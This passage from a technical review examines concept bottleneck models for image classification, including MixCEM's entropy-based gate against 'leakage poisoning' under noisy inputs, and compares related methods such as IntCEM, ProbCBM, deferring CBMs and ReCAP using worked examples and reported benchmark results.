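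The gate has no parameters of its own and training includes no OOD images, so the gate protects the prediction only if unfamiliar inputs make the concept predictions less certain. As evidence that they do, *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* reports that the concept probabilities of a CEM trained on CUB had significantly higher entropy on noisy bird photographs than on clean ones.

### What a correction changes

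When a person corrects a concept, the model replaces *p* with 1 or 0. The effect depends heavily on whether this happens only in step 5, where *p* mixes the two vectors, or also in step 4, where *p* sets the gate. A corrected probability has zero entropy, so using it in step 4 would open the gate fully. Correcting a concept in a noisy photograph would then let in the whole poisoned residual.

The paper describes the replacement as part of computing the mixed vector, which implies that the gate keeps the model's original probability. This reading also fits the stated aim, which is that a correction to an OOD input should change the concept's vector to a constant. But the paper never says explicitly which probability sets the gate, so anyone who reimplements the model should check this detail. On this reading, the original prediction determines how much of the residual survives the correction:

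| Original probability of webbed feet | Gate | Vector after correction to "present" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 | (1.00, 0.30) |
| 0.60 | 0.03 | (0.96, 0.41) |
| 0.95 | 0.71 | (−0.07, 2.94) |
| 0.05 | 0.71 | (−0.07, 2.94) |

Because the label predictor is linear, its output after a person has corrected every concept splits into two parts. The logit of class *k* is

zₖ = bₖ + Σᵢ wₖᵢ · c̄ᵢ + Σᵢ gᵢ (wₖᵢ · rᵢ)

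where c̄ᵢ and rᵢ are the global embedding and residual for the corrected value of concept *i*, wₖᵢ is the label predictor's weight vector for that concept and class, and bₖ is a constant. In the first sum, each concept contributes one of two fixed numbers to each class, exactly as in a plain concept bottleneck model (CBM) with a linear label predictor. Everything that still depends on the image is in the second sum. With all its gates closed, MixCEM would be a plain CBM, and noise could not affect the answer. With its gates open it behaves like a CEM.

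### The three-part loss

The training loss is

L = L(label) + λ_c L(concepts) + λ_p L(prior)

The label loss is the cross-entropy of the model's prediction, and it trains the whole path, including the residuals. The concept loss is the average cross-entropy of the concept probabilities. It trains *p* to predict its concept, so the gate reflects uncertainty about that concept.

The prior loss is the cross-entropy of a second prediction for the same image. For this prediction, the model leaves out every residual and uses the true concept labels to choose between c̄⁺ and c̄⁻. The gates are mostly open on the training images, so without this loss the network could put most of the label information into the residuals, and the global embeddings might be nearly useless on their own. The prior loss trains the global embeddings at full strength on every image, regardless of the gate values.

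For example, if the model assigns a bird's correct species a probability of 90% with the residuals and 50% without them, the label loss is 0.11 and the prior loss is 0.69. With λ_p set to 1, as on every task except CIFAR-10, most of the loss left to reduce comes from the prediction without residuals. But the global embeddings can't contain more information than the concepts do, so when the gates are closed, the model again can't tell the grebe from the crow.

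### Random corrections, dropped residuals and calibration

During training, MixCEM has a 25% chance of replacing a concept's predicted probability with its true value, which trains the label predictor to handle corrections. CEMs use the same technique. MixCEM also randomly sets a concept's residuals to zero, with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 depending on the task, so that the label predictor learns to work with any subset of them.

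The model continues to drop residuals after training. For each image, it averages the predictions from 50 random selections, much like Monte Carlo dropout. Only the last steps need repeating, so processing an image from CUB took 1.50 milliseconds, compared with 1.44 for a CEM.

This averaging also down-weights residuals, but it doesn't depend on the image. If one poisoned residual would lower the probability of "waterbird" from 99% to 1%, and the model drops it half the time, the average probability is about 50%. On CelebA the chosen dropout probability was 0.9, so each residual was used in about five of the 50 predictions.

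After training, Platt scaling adjusts each concept's probability with its own slope and intercept, which are fitted to validation images while the rest of the model stays fixed. If the slope for "webbed feet" is 0.5 and the intercept is zero, a probability of 95% becomes 81% and the gate falls from 0.71 to 0.31. The validation images are in-distribution, so this correction helps close the gate on unfamiliar inputs only to the extent that it is also right for them.

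### The main rival, and accuracy on clean images

*Learning to Receive Help* (2023) introduced the intervention-aware CEM (IntCEM), MixCEM's strongest competitor. IntCEM has no gate. It simulates series of corrections during training, penalises mistakes made after them more heavily, and learns a policy for choosing which concept a person should correct next. On CUB, with a quarter of the concepts corrected, IntCEM was right 94.1% of the time when its learned policy chose the concepts and 88.5% when they were chosen at random.

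*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* compares the models on the full and reduced versions of CUB and AwA2, and on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. For CIFAR-10, CLIP scored each image against 143 text descriptions, and a concept counts as present if its score is above the median. For CelebA, the label is the combination of eight facial attributes, and the models receive only six of them as concepts. The table gives label accuracy before any corrections.

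| Model | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% | 80.1% | 34.9% |
| IntCEM | 73.3% | 72.6% | 89.5% | 88.7% | 78.5% | 36.9% |
| MixCEM | 76.5% | 74.5% | 89.9% | 88.7% | 78.6% | 35.6% |

MixCEM scores at most 1.5 points below the CEM, and reducing the number of concepts lowers its score by two points on CUB and about one on AwA2. It therefore keeps the main benefit of a bypass. Its concept predictions are slightly worse than the best competitor's on most tasks and clearly worse on CUB, where their average AUROC was 88.0%, compared with 94.5% for a Hybrid CBM.

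The paper also reports that MixCEM trains faster than IntCEM because it doesn't simulate series of corrections. An epoch took 60 seconds instead of 94 on CIFAR-10, and 50 seconds instead of 54 on the full CUB task, though the CUB difference is within the variation between runs.

### Corrections on clean and noisy images

On clean images, MixCEM gained about as much from random corrections as IntCEM did, and sometimes more. The paper also says that MixCEM has the highest average accuracy across the whole series of corrections on every task, for both clean and noisy images. But on clean CIFAR-10 images, it reports a higher average for IntCEM (88.7%) than for MixCEM (87.7%).

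The advantage is much larger on images with salt-and-pepper noise. On AwA2 with nine concepts, MixCEM's accuracy after corrections was up to about 48 points higher than the CEM's and 41 points higher than IntCEM's. The nine concepts, which include "stripes", "flippers" and "fierce", aren't enough to distinguish all 50 species. With all nine corrected, MixCEM still did better than a network that received only the concepts, which suggests that its residuals supplied useful information from the noisy photographs.

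MixCEM did worst on CIFAR-10. The next table gives accuracy on noisy images, and its last column gives the estimated accuracy achievable from the corrected concepts alone.

| Concepts corrected | CEM | IntCEM | MixCEM | Corrected concepts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 32.4% | 32.8% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 42.2% | 48.5% | 48.8% | 63.9% |
| 40% | 54.6% | 65.4% | 67.6% | 81.9% |
| 60% | 62.7% | 73.1% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
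| 80% | 71.5% | 80.2% | 85.8% | 90.0% |
| All | 75.3% | 82.9% | 88.9% | 91.3% |

MixCEM outperforms the competing models but breaks the bound at every level of correction, by as much as 15 points. The paper attributes this to noisy concept labels, since CLIP makes mistakes and the concepts are hard for the models to predict. That may explain the middle rows, where the model still has to predict some concepts. It doesn't explain the last row, because the network in the last column is given the same noisy labels and still reaches 91.3%.

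The last row also gives an indication of how much leakage poisoning remains. On clean CIFAR-10 images, all three models reach between 90% and 93% accuracy once every concept is correct. Adding noise then lowers accuracy by 15 points for the CEM, 10 for IntCEM and 4 for MixCEM. If all of MixCEM's gates had closed, the noise could not have changed its predictions, and its accuracy would probably have been close to 91%.

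The harm is clearest on CelebA. With all six concepts corrected, noise reduced the CEM's accuracy from 55% to 12% and IntCEM's from 69% to 33%. A probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM), which represents each concept by a distribution over vectors, scored 63.0% on both clean and noisy images. Correcting a concept in ProbCBM replaces that concept's vector with a learned constant, so once a person has corrected every concept, the prediction no longer depends on the image.

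This result also shows that the estimated bound is too low. The network used to estimate the best accuracy achievable from the six concepts got only 54.8%, but the fully corrected ProbCBM reached 63.0% from the same six. The paper mentions CelebA as a task where MixCEM exceeds the bound and so must be using helpful leakage under noise. But a model could exceed 54.8% using the concepts alone, so this result doesn't show leakage. The paper also says that MixCEM falls below the bound on CelebA only briefly, but the shortfall would be larger against a better estimate.

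MixCEM can also use IntCEM's training procedure, a combination called MixIntCEM. On the tasks based on CUB, MixIntCEM's learned policy for choosing corrections did much better than random choices and gave the best results of any model on OOD images. IntCEM with its own policy was sometimes better on clean images when the concepts were complete.

### Blur, new digits and changed backgrounds

The researchers repeated the experiment with blurred images, images reduced in resolution, and images rotated and rescaled at random. MixCEM again gained the most from corrections. When they reduced images to a quarter of their size and corrected every concept, MixCEM was up to about 20 points more accurate than the CEM and IntCEM.

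In a more severe test, the researchers trained the models on sets of eleven handwritten digits, then replaced the digits with street-view house numbers at test time. The models had to predict whether the digits added up to more than a quarter of the maximum possible sum, with only five of the digits available as concepts. With all five concepts corrected, MixCEM's AUROC was about 31 points higher than the CEM's, 7 points higher than IntCEM's and 3 points higher than ProbCBM's. The lead over the CEM is weak evidence about distribution shift, because the researchers found it very difficult to get CEMs to perform well on this task at all.

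Before any corrections, MixCEM classified 29.7% of the images correctly on CUB with 22 concepts and 5% noise, compared with 24.1% for the CEM. This advantage disappeared above 10% noise, although MixCEM still improved more than the CEM once corrections began.

TravelingBirds tests whether models rely on backgrounds, as the Waterbirds classifier does. It places the CUB birds on new backgrounds that match the species during training and change at test time. For example, yellow-headed blackbirds appear on aircraft carriers in the training set and in saunas in the test set. With the reduced set of concepts, MixCEM was the most accurate model on both kinds of background, and with every concept corrected it beat IntCEM by more than ten points on the changed ones. But with the full set of concepts and no corrections, ProbCBM, the plain CBM and the Hybrid CBM all did better than MixCEM on the changed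 backgrounds.

The paper attributes the good results on TravelingBirds to the global embeddings, because all birds with a given concept share them, whatever the background. The gate probably contributes less here than under noise. A sauna behind a yellow-headed blackbird doesn't hide the bird's yellow throat, so the concept prediction can stay confident while the residual carries misleading information about the background.

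### When entropy gives the wrong weight

The gate fails most directly when the model is confidently wrong about a concept, which is also when correction is most needed. If noise makes the model assign "webbed feet" a probability of 5% for a mallard, the gate is 0.71. A birdwatcher who corrects the mistake gets the right global embedding plus 71% of a residual computed from a corrupted image. The correction would have worked much better if the model had been unsure, with a probability of 50% or 60%.

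The gate can also close wrongly on a familiar image. When a mallard swims with its feet under water, the model may reasonably give webbed feet a probability of 60%, and the gate then blocks 97% of that concept's residual. Correcting the concept doesn't reopen the gate. A wrongly closed gate usually does less harm than a wrongly open one, because the residuals of the other 21 concepts can carry the same information about the bird. A single open gate can let a large, misleading residual through.

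The gate can also be too high for rare concepts when an image provides no evidence about them. Suppose only 5% of animals in the training set have flippers, and an image is too corrupted to show whether the animal has them. The calibrated probability of flippers is then 5% rather than 50%, so the gate is 0.71. On most tasks, training gives rare labels extra weight, which should move uninformed predictions towards 50%, but Platt scaling with the ordinary loss would tend to move them back. The CIFAR-10 concepts avoid this problem because each is present in half of the images.

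The gate's absolute value also doesn't limit the residual's influence, because the label depends only on their product. During training, a concept that the model usually predicts at 60% could acquire residuals about 25 times larger than those of a concept it predicts at 95%, and both would have the same effect on the label. If noise then made the model confident about the difficult concept, that concept's contribution would grow 25-fold. (The concept probability depends on the residuals too, which may discourage such large values.)

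Hein and colleagues' theorem about ReLU networks implies that the gate can fail completely for extreme inputs. Each concept probability is a sigmoid of a linear function of *h*, so it typically approaches 0 or 1 far from the training data, and the gate opens fully. The residual usually grows at the same time, and nothing in MixCEM prevents this.

### Which component provides the protection

The paper varies MixCEM's settings one at a time, mostly on CUB with 22 concepts and a quarter of the training data. The weight on the prior loss, λ_p, had the clearest effect. Small values made corrections less effective on both clean and noisy images, and results were stable once λ_p reached about 1.

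Residual dropout had little effect on CUB. Accuracy after corrections was high even without it, and only a dropout probability of 1, which removes the residuals, noticeably reduced accuracy before corrections. On CelebA, dropout clearly helped on noisy images. Random corrections during training helped less than they do for CEMs, probably because the prior loss already trains the label predictor on fully corrected concepts.

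None of these experiments removes only the gate, so MixCEM's advantage over the CEM could come largely from the prior loss. This possibility is supported by the finding that corrections still greatly improved accuracy on clean and noisy images when the researchers removed the concept loss by setting λ_c to zero. Without that loss, *p* is a poorer estimate of whether the concept is present, and its entropy should be a poorer guide to when the residual is reliable. IntCEM's results on CIFAR-10 also support it. IntCEM has no gate, but with every concept corrected on noisy images, it closes more than half of the gap between the CEM and MixCEM. On AwA2 with nine concepts, though, IntCEM's training helped much less.

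The best evidence for the gate comes from Platt scaling, which improved results on noisy images, particularly on the reduced versions of CUB and AwA2. Scaling changes *p*, which affects both the gate and the mixing of the two vectors. Once a person has corrected every concept, the original *p* no longer affects the mixing, so any remaining difference must come through the gate. The paper plots the results but does not separately analyse the point at which every concept has been corrected. On CelebA, scaling made the results worse, and the researchers left it out.

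A direct test of whether the gates' response to uncertainty helps would be to train a second MixCEM with the same prior loss and dropout, but with each concept's gate fixed at its average value on familiar images. Fixing the gates at 1 would be less fair, because it would also increase the residuals' overall influence. If the two models were equally accurate on noisy images with every concept corrected, the response to uncertainty would not be improving accuracy there. Another test would be to shuffle the gates between images at test time, which would preserve their distribution but break their connection with each image's uncertainty.

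### Limitations the researchers acknowledge

MixCEM has more parameters and settings than a CEM. The global embeddings add only 2 × 112 × 16 = 3,584 numbers for the full CUB task, so the larger burden is choosing λ_p, the dropout probability and whether to calibrate. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* suggests 1 for λ_p and 0.5 for the dropout probability when a developer lacks the resources to tune them.

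The paper also acknowledges that when the concepts are incomplete, corrections to noisy images don't always restore the model's accuracy on clean ones. A closed gate removes the misleading residual but can't replace the information that the residual used to carry.

The other acknowledged failure occurs when a shift makes a concept unrecognisable to the expert as well. If a photograph is too corrupted for a birdwatcher to see the feet, nobody can correct "webbed feet", and the model must rely on its own probability for both the mixing and the gate. The researchers leave the problem of blocking harmful leakage without knowing the concept's true value to future work.

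## Other treatments of unreliable concepts

MixCEM's gate can fail when the model is confidently wrong about a concept, and the gate doesn't change the concept's predicted value. Other concept models represent uncertainty about a concept in more detail, ask a person about the concept, or leave it out. Some researchers test whether a concept means what its name suggests, and one argues for keeping the leaked information and training the model to use it safely.

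### Distributions over concepts

ProbCBM predicts a distribution over vectors for each concept. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) measures each concept's uncertainty by multiplying the variances of the vector's components, so a wider distribution counts as more uncertain. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) reports that ProbCBM's uncertainty rises on CUB and AwA2 when something hides the relevant part of the image, and that this uncertainty helps people choose which concepts to correct.

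The evidence is mixed. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* checked a few random images and found that ProbCBM's uncertainty was often low for concepts that were hard to see. The uncertainty scale may have contributed to this result. Halving each of 16 variances divides their product by 65,536, so if the researchers rescaled the products linearly to between 0 and 1, most would be near zero.

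ProbCBM resisted noise on CelebA because it replaced each corrected concept's vector with a constant, so this result doesn't show that its uncertainty estimates were good.

*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) represents the concept logits by a joint normal distribution, which includes how they vary together. Correcting one concept therefore updates the others. If a person changes the logit of concept 1 from its mean μ₁ to η₁, the new mean for concept 2 is

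μ₂ + (covariance of 1 and 2 / variance of 1) × (η₁ − μ₁)

Suppose the mean logits are −2 for webbed feet and −1 for a flat bill, each has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 2. If a birdwatcher sets the webbed-feet logit to 3, the mean logit for a flat bill rises to −1 + 0.5 × 5 = 1.5. The probability of a flat bill at the mean logit rises from 27% to 82%, even though nobody has checked the bill. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds dependencies like this between concepts to an existing CBM without retraining it from scratch.

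This reduces the number of corrections needed when new images follow the same patterns as the training data. But if most web-footed birds in training were ducks, correcting a gull's feet to "webbed" would wrongly raise the probability of a flat bill. A shift in which concepts occur together could therefore make a correct intervention introduce errors in other concepts.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends the joint distribution to residual units, so correcting a concept can also change the information that bypasses the concepts. The residual should depend on the concepts only moderately, because corrections barely affect it if it is independent of them, and it mostly repeats them if the dependence is too strong.

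The model also samples each residual unit as 0 or 1, which may give some protection against leakage poisoning. If the extra unit in the earlier Hybrid CBM example could only be 0 or 1, noise could not push it to −2, and the corrected mallard's probability of being a waterbird would be at least 99%. Noise could still switch the unit to the wrong value, which would matter for a bird like the grebe that the concepts don't identify.

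### Asking a fallible expert

Most intervention experiments assume that a person knows which concepts to correct and always corrects them accurately. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) drops both assumptions. Each concept predictor has an extra "defer" output, and when that output scores highest, the system uses the human's answer. The label predictor can defer in the same way.

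A wrong answer costs 1, whoever gives it, and each deferral costs λ. The ideal rule is therefore to defer if

P(model is wrong) > λ + P(human is wrong)

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about a mallard's feet and λ is 0.1. The system should ask a birdwatcher who is wrong about such photographs 10% of the time, because 0.1 + λ is 0.2, which is less than 0.3. It should not ask one who is wrong 25% of the time, because the sum is then 0.35.

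This cost has no useful gradient, so Pugnana and colleagues train with a substitute. In its simplest form, the loss for one concept is

L = −log p(true value) − [human is right] × log p(defer)

where the bracket is 1 if the human's label for that training image is correct and 0 otherwise. A version for λ above zero weakens the reward for deferring and adds a penalty for deferring when the human is wrong. Pugnana and colleagues prove that the substitute is consistent, meaning that a model that minimises it also minimises the original cost. This requires the concept and label predictors to have separate parameters, which they arrange by training a shared image encoder first and then freezing it.

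The guarantee applies to average loss on data like the training data. It doesn't ensure that the "defer" output will have the highest score on an unfamiliar image, so deferral can fail in the same way as a learned gate.

One experiment used CIFAR-10 images with real human labels, 16 concepts that don't fully determine the class, and simulated experts who were always right about the concepts. These are the accuracies with free deferral (λ = 0):

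| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Can defer concepts and the label | 98.4% |
| Can defer only the label | 91.9% |
| Can defer only concepts | 90.7% |
| No concepts, can defer the label | 94.7% |

The full model still predicted 82% of the labels itself. At λ = 0.5 its accuracy fell to 83%, about the same as an ordinary CBM.

On CUB, the simulated experts made mistakes about concepts but knew every species. (The captions of the results for both datasets state the reverse, but the rest of the paper supports this reading.) Deferring concepts brought no clear overall benefit, but it could still help in individual cases. For example, the model deferred five of the 112 concepts for a sparrow partly hidden by grass, and the human's answers corrected the species prediction even though some of those answers were wrong.

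### Withholding concepts

A classifier can reach a correct medical diagnosis from incorrectly predicted concepts, and label accuracy does not measure these concept errors. *ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by estimating each concept's uncertainty for each image with Monte Carlo dropout. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, ReCAP sets the concept's value to "abstain" instead of "present" or "absent".

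The system then requests concepts one at a time. It measures the remaining doubt about the diagnosis by the Gibbs error, G = 1 − Σ p(*y*)², which is 0.5 for an even choice between two diagnoses and 0 for a certain one. For each candidate concept it computes

score = Σₐ p(*a*)³ G(*a*)

where *a* runs over the three possible answers and G(*a*) is the doubt left after that answer. The lowest score wins. The rule comes from counting pairs of cases with different diagnoses that the answers so far haven't separated, and the cube gives extra credit to questions that split the cases evenly.

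Suppose the same rule chose concepts for a bird that is equally likely to be a waterbird or a landbird.

| Concept | What the answer reveals | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Webbed feet | Splits the birds evenly and leaves the label 90% certain | 0.045 |
| Facing left | Splits the birds evenly but says nothing about the label | 0.125 |
| Wing pattern | Settles the label, but the predictor abstains on 80% of birds | 0.256 |
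| Pouched bill | Present in 10% of birds, all of them waterbirds | 0.360 |

The high score for wing pattern is intended, because the system should avoid concepts it probably can't read. But the rule also ranks a useless concept, "facing left", ahead of the informative "pouched bill". Favoring even splits helps when two findings are informative only together. In simulations, ReCAP did better than a rule based on information gain when the data contained a strong combination of this kind, and worse when it was weak or absent.

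Nahiduzzaman and colleagues prove that choosing concepts greedily achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible value of this objective for a fixed number of concepts. The bound weakens if the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. It concerns how well the predicted concepts separate the diagnoses and doesn't guarantee that any concept is predicted correctly.

After choosing concepts, ReCAP removes those that make little difference to the diagnosis. The next table gives averages over five medical imaging datasets. Generative IP, the strongest competing method on reliability, chooses concepts by information gain.

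| Measure | Generative IP | ReCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations with no wrong concept | 65.4% | 84.7% |
| Correct diagnoses with at least one wrong concept | 27.1% | 9.6% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 83.8% | 85.8% |
| Concepts per explanation | 4.71 | 2.02 |

Much of the improvement probably comes from shorter explanations, which have fewer chances to contain a mistake. If errors were independent, these figures would imply an error rate per concept of about 9% for Generative IP and 8% for ReCAP. Better selection seems to contribute too, because on a dataset of blood cells ReCAP stayed above 90% reliability when the number of concepts was fixed at any value from two to ten.

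Accounting for uncertainty alone did not make explanations more reliable. Two related methods that exclude or penalise uncertain concepts produced error-free explanations in 64.0% and 57.8% of cases, fewer than Generative IP. ReCAP also depends on dropout, which tends to underestimate uncertainty on unfamiliar images. Abstentions can also mislead the diagnosis predictor, which uses them as evidence. If the system abstained mostly on one disease during training, the predictor might classify a blurred image of another disease as that one.

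### Testing whether a concept is stable

When a concept detector and a label predictor train together, the detector's output for "webbed feet" can come to represent whatever helps that particular label predictor. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) tests for this by training several concept bottleneck models separately and swapping their parts. If the concepts have their intended meanings, one model's detector should work with another's label predictor.

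On CUB with full concept supervision, swapping lowered accuracy only from 70.7% to 70.2%. In a five-class task with computer-generated shapes, the result depended on the weight of the concept loss. The last column is for detectors trained with five label predictors at once, each given a different random subset of the concepts.

| Weight of concept loss | Concepts predicted correctly | Accuracy, original pair | Accuracy, swapped | Swapped, five label predictors |
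|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 100% | 26.1% | 48.6% |
| 0.01 | 51.6% | 99.6% | 20.5% | 27.1% |

At the lowest weight, the original pairs had almost perfect accuracy, although their concept predictions were little better than chance. Training with several label predictors makes a private code less useful, but it nearly doubled the swapped accuracy only at the middle weight.

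Disagreement among the separately trained detectors is another estimate of doubt for a single image. For a photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, five detectors gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. Four of them were confident, so a gate like MixCEM's would have been at least 0.81 in those four models. The disagreement among all five, calculated as for any ensemble, is 0.68 bits, so a gate equal to one minus the disagreement would be 0.32. The label prediction for this bird was wrong, and across CUB, errors were more common when disagreement about the label was greater.

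The study did not test shifted inputs. Swapping also can't reveal a mistake that all the detectors share. If every detector used water in the background as evidence of webbed feet, their parts would still be interchangeable and they would agree about a landbird beside a lake.

### Measuring dependence on a side channel

A side channel is another name for a bypass, such as the extra units of a Hybrid CBM. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) measure how often the side channel decides the label. They make each prediction twice, once normally and once with the image's side-channel value replaced by values from the training images. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of predictions that stay the same, so a high score means the model depends little on the side channel.

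In the Hybrid CBM example, the extra unit was 1 for waterbirds and 0 for landbirds. If both values are equally common, averaging over them lowers the grebe's probability of being a waterbird from 88% to 46%, so its label changes to landbird. The mallard stays a waterbird and the crow a landbird, so the score over these three birds is 67%.

The score is an estimate from a sample of images. Debot and Marra give a 95% interval of 58% to 62% for a score of 60% on 1,000 images, but the bound they cite gives about 56% to 64%.

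Models trained only for accuracy depended heavily on their side channels, even on a task that the concepts fully determined. Adding a penalty for differences between the two predictions reduced this dependence and made corrections more effective. On CelebA, the accuracy of a model with a linear label predictor fell only from 84.9% to 84.7%, while the model's largest weights shifted towards the named concepts.

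A model with a high score on ordinary images can still be vulnerable to leakage poisoning. A clean image of a mallard counts as independent of the side channel, but noise in the extra unit can still change its label. A system could compare the predictions made with and without the side channel for each new image and use the one without it when they differ, but this would also discard useful information about birds like the grebe.

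### Training with leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that leakage is often necessary, because annotators rarely label every concept a task needs. He was also the first author of *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*. He splits each concept's representation into a part that an intervention changes and a residual that it leaves alone, and calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions:

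- **Sufficiency:** the residuals contain all the information about the label that the image provides beyond the concepts. Formally, I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), where I is mutual information, R the residuals, C the true concepts, X the image and Y the label.
- **Localisation:** what a concept reveals about the label is in the part that an intervention changes. If the residual also encoded "no webbed feet", it would continue to count against a waterbird after a birdwatcher corrected the concept.

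To encourage both, he adds a loss that sets every concept to its true value and leaves the residuals in place:

L = −log P(*y* | image, all concepts corrected)

MixCEM's prior loss also uses the true concepts but removes the residuals. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that, if the label predictor is flexible enough and localisation already holds, minimising the new loss maximises I(Y; R | C) and so achieves sufficiency. He does not prove that localisation holds, but hypothesises that training favours it because using the corrected values is simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere.

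In one test of this hypothesis, he applied the loss to an ordinary classifier with no concept loss and treated some of its units as concepts. Those units came to predict the matching concepts with an average AUROC of 81%, and correcting them improved the predicted labels.

The main experiment used CUB with 22 concepts. It compared a leaky model, a Hybrid CBM with 500 extra units, with a CBM whose label predictor was trained on the true concept labels, which minimizes leakage.

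| Measure | Leaky model with the new loss | Non-leaky CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy before corrections | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Average concept AUROC | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The extra units probably account for most of this difference in accuracy, since a Hybrid CBM with 50 of them had already reached 72% without the new loss. The loss mainly made corrections more effective. Correcting concepts strongly increased the large Hybrid CBM's accuracy when it was trained with the loss, but hardly helped otherwise.

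The usual objection to leakage is that it undermines explanation, because a person who sees only the concepts can't reconstruct how the model reached its answer. Some researchers therefore try to remove it. Almudévar and colleagues' Minimal CBM, for example, learns to predict each bottleneck unit from its one concept, which reveals any information in the unit that the concept doesn't account for.

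Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation of an accurate prediction is more useful than an inaccurate model. He also compares the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 4.5 for two non-leaky models trained from different random starts and 2.0 without the new loss.

This shows that the leaky model uses the important concepts in a similar way, but not that they explain most of its predictions. The 500 extra units could have a large combined influence even if each weight is small. The accuracy gap also means that the leaky and non-leaky models disagree on at least a quarter of the images. Debot and Marra's score would measure the dependence more directly. The defence is more convincing for a user who wants accurate labels and effective corrections than for one who needs the concepts to explain the whole decision.

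Espinosa Zarlenga calls shortcut learning a legitimate concern but sets it aside as a general problem of neural networks. He acknowledges that leakage can make corrections less effective under distribution shift, but does not test shifted inputs. His experiments vary the dataset and how complete or noisy its concept labels are.

The new loss could even increase the risk of leakage poisoning, because it rewards the label predictor for using the residuals after every concept has been corrected, which is when a corrupted residual is harmful. IntCEM is trained with a similar loss, and noise still halved its accuracy on CelebA after every concept had been corrected. Running the leaky CUB model on noisy photographs with every concept corrected would show whether its leakage remains benign under noise.
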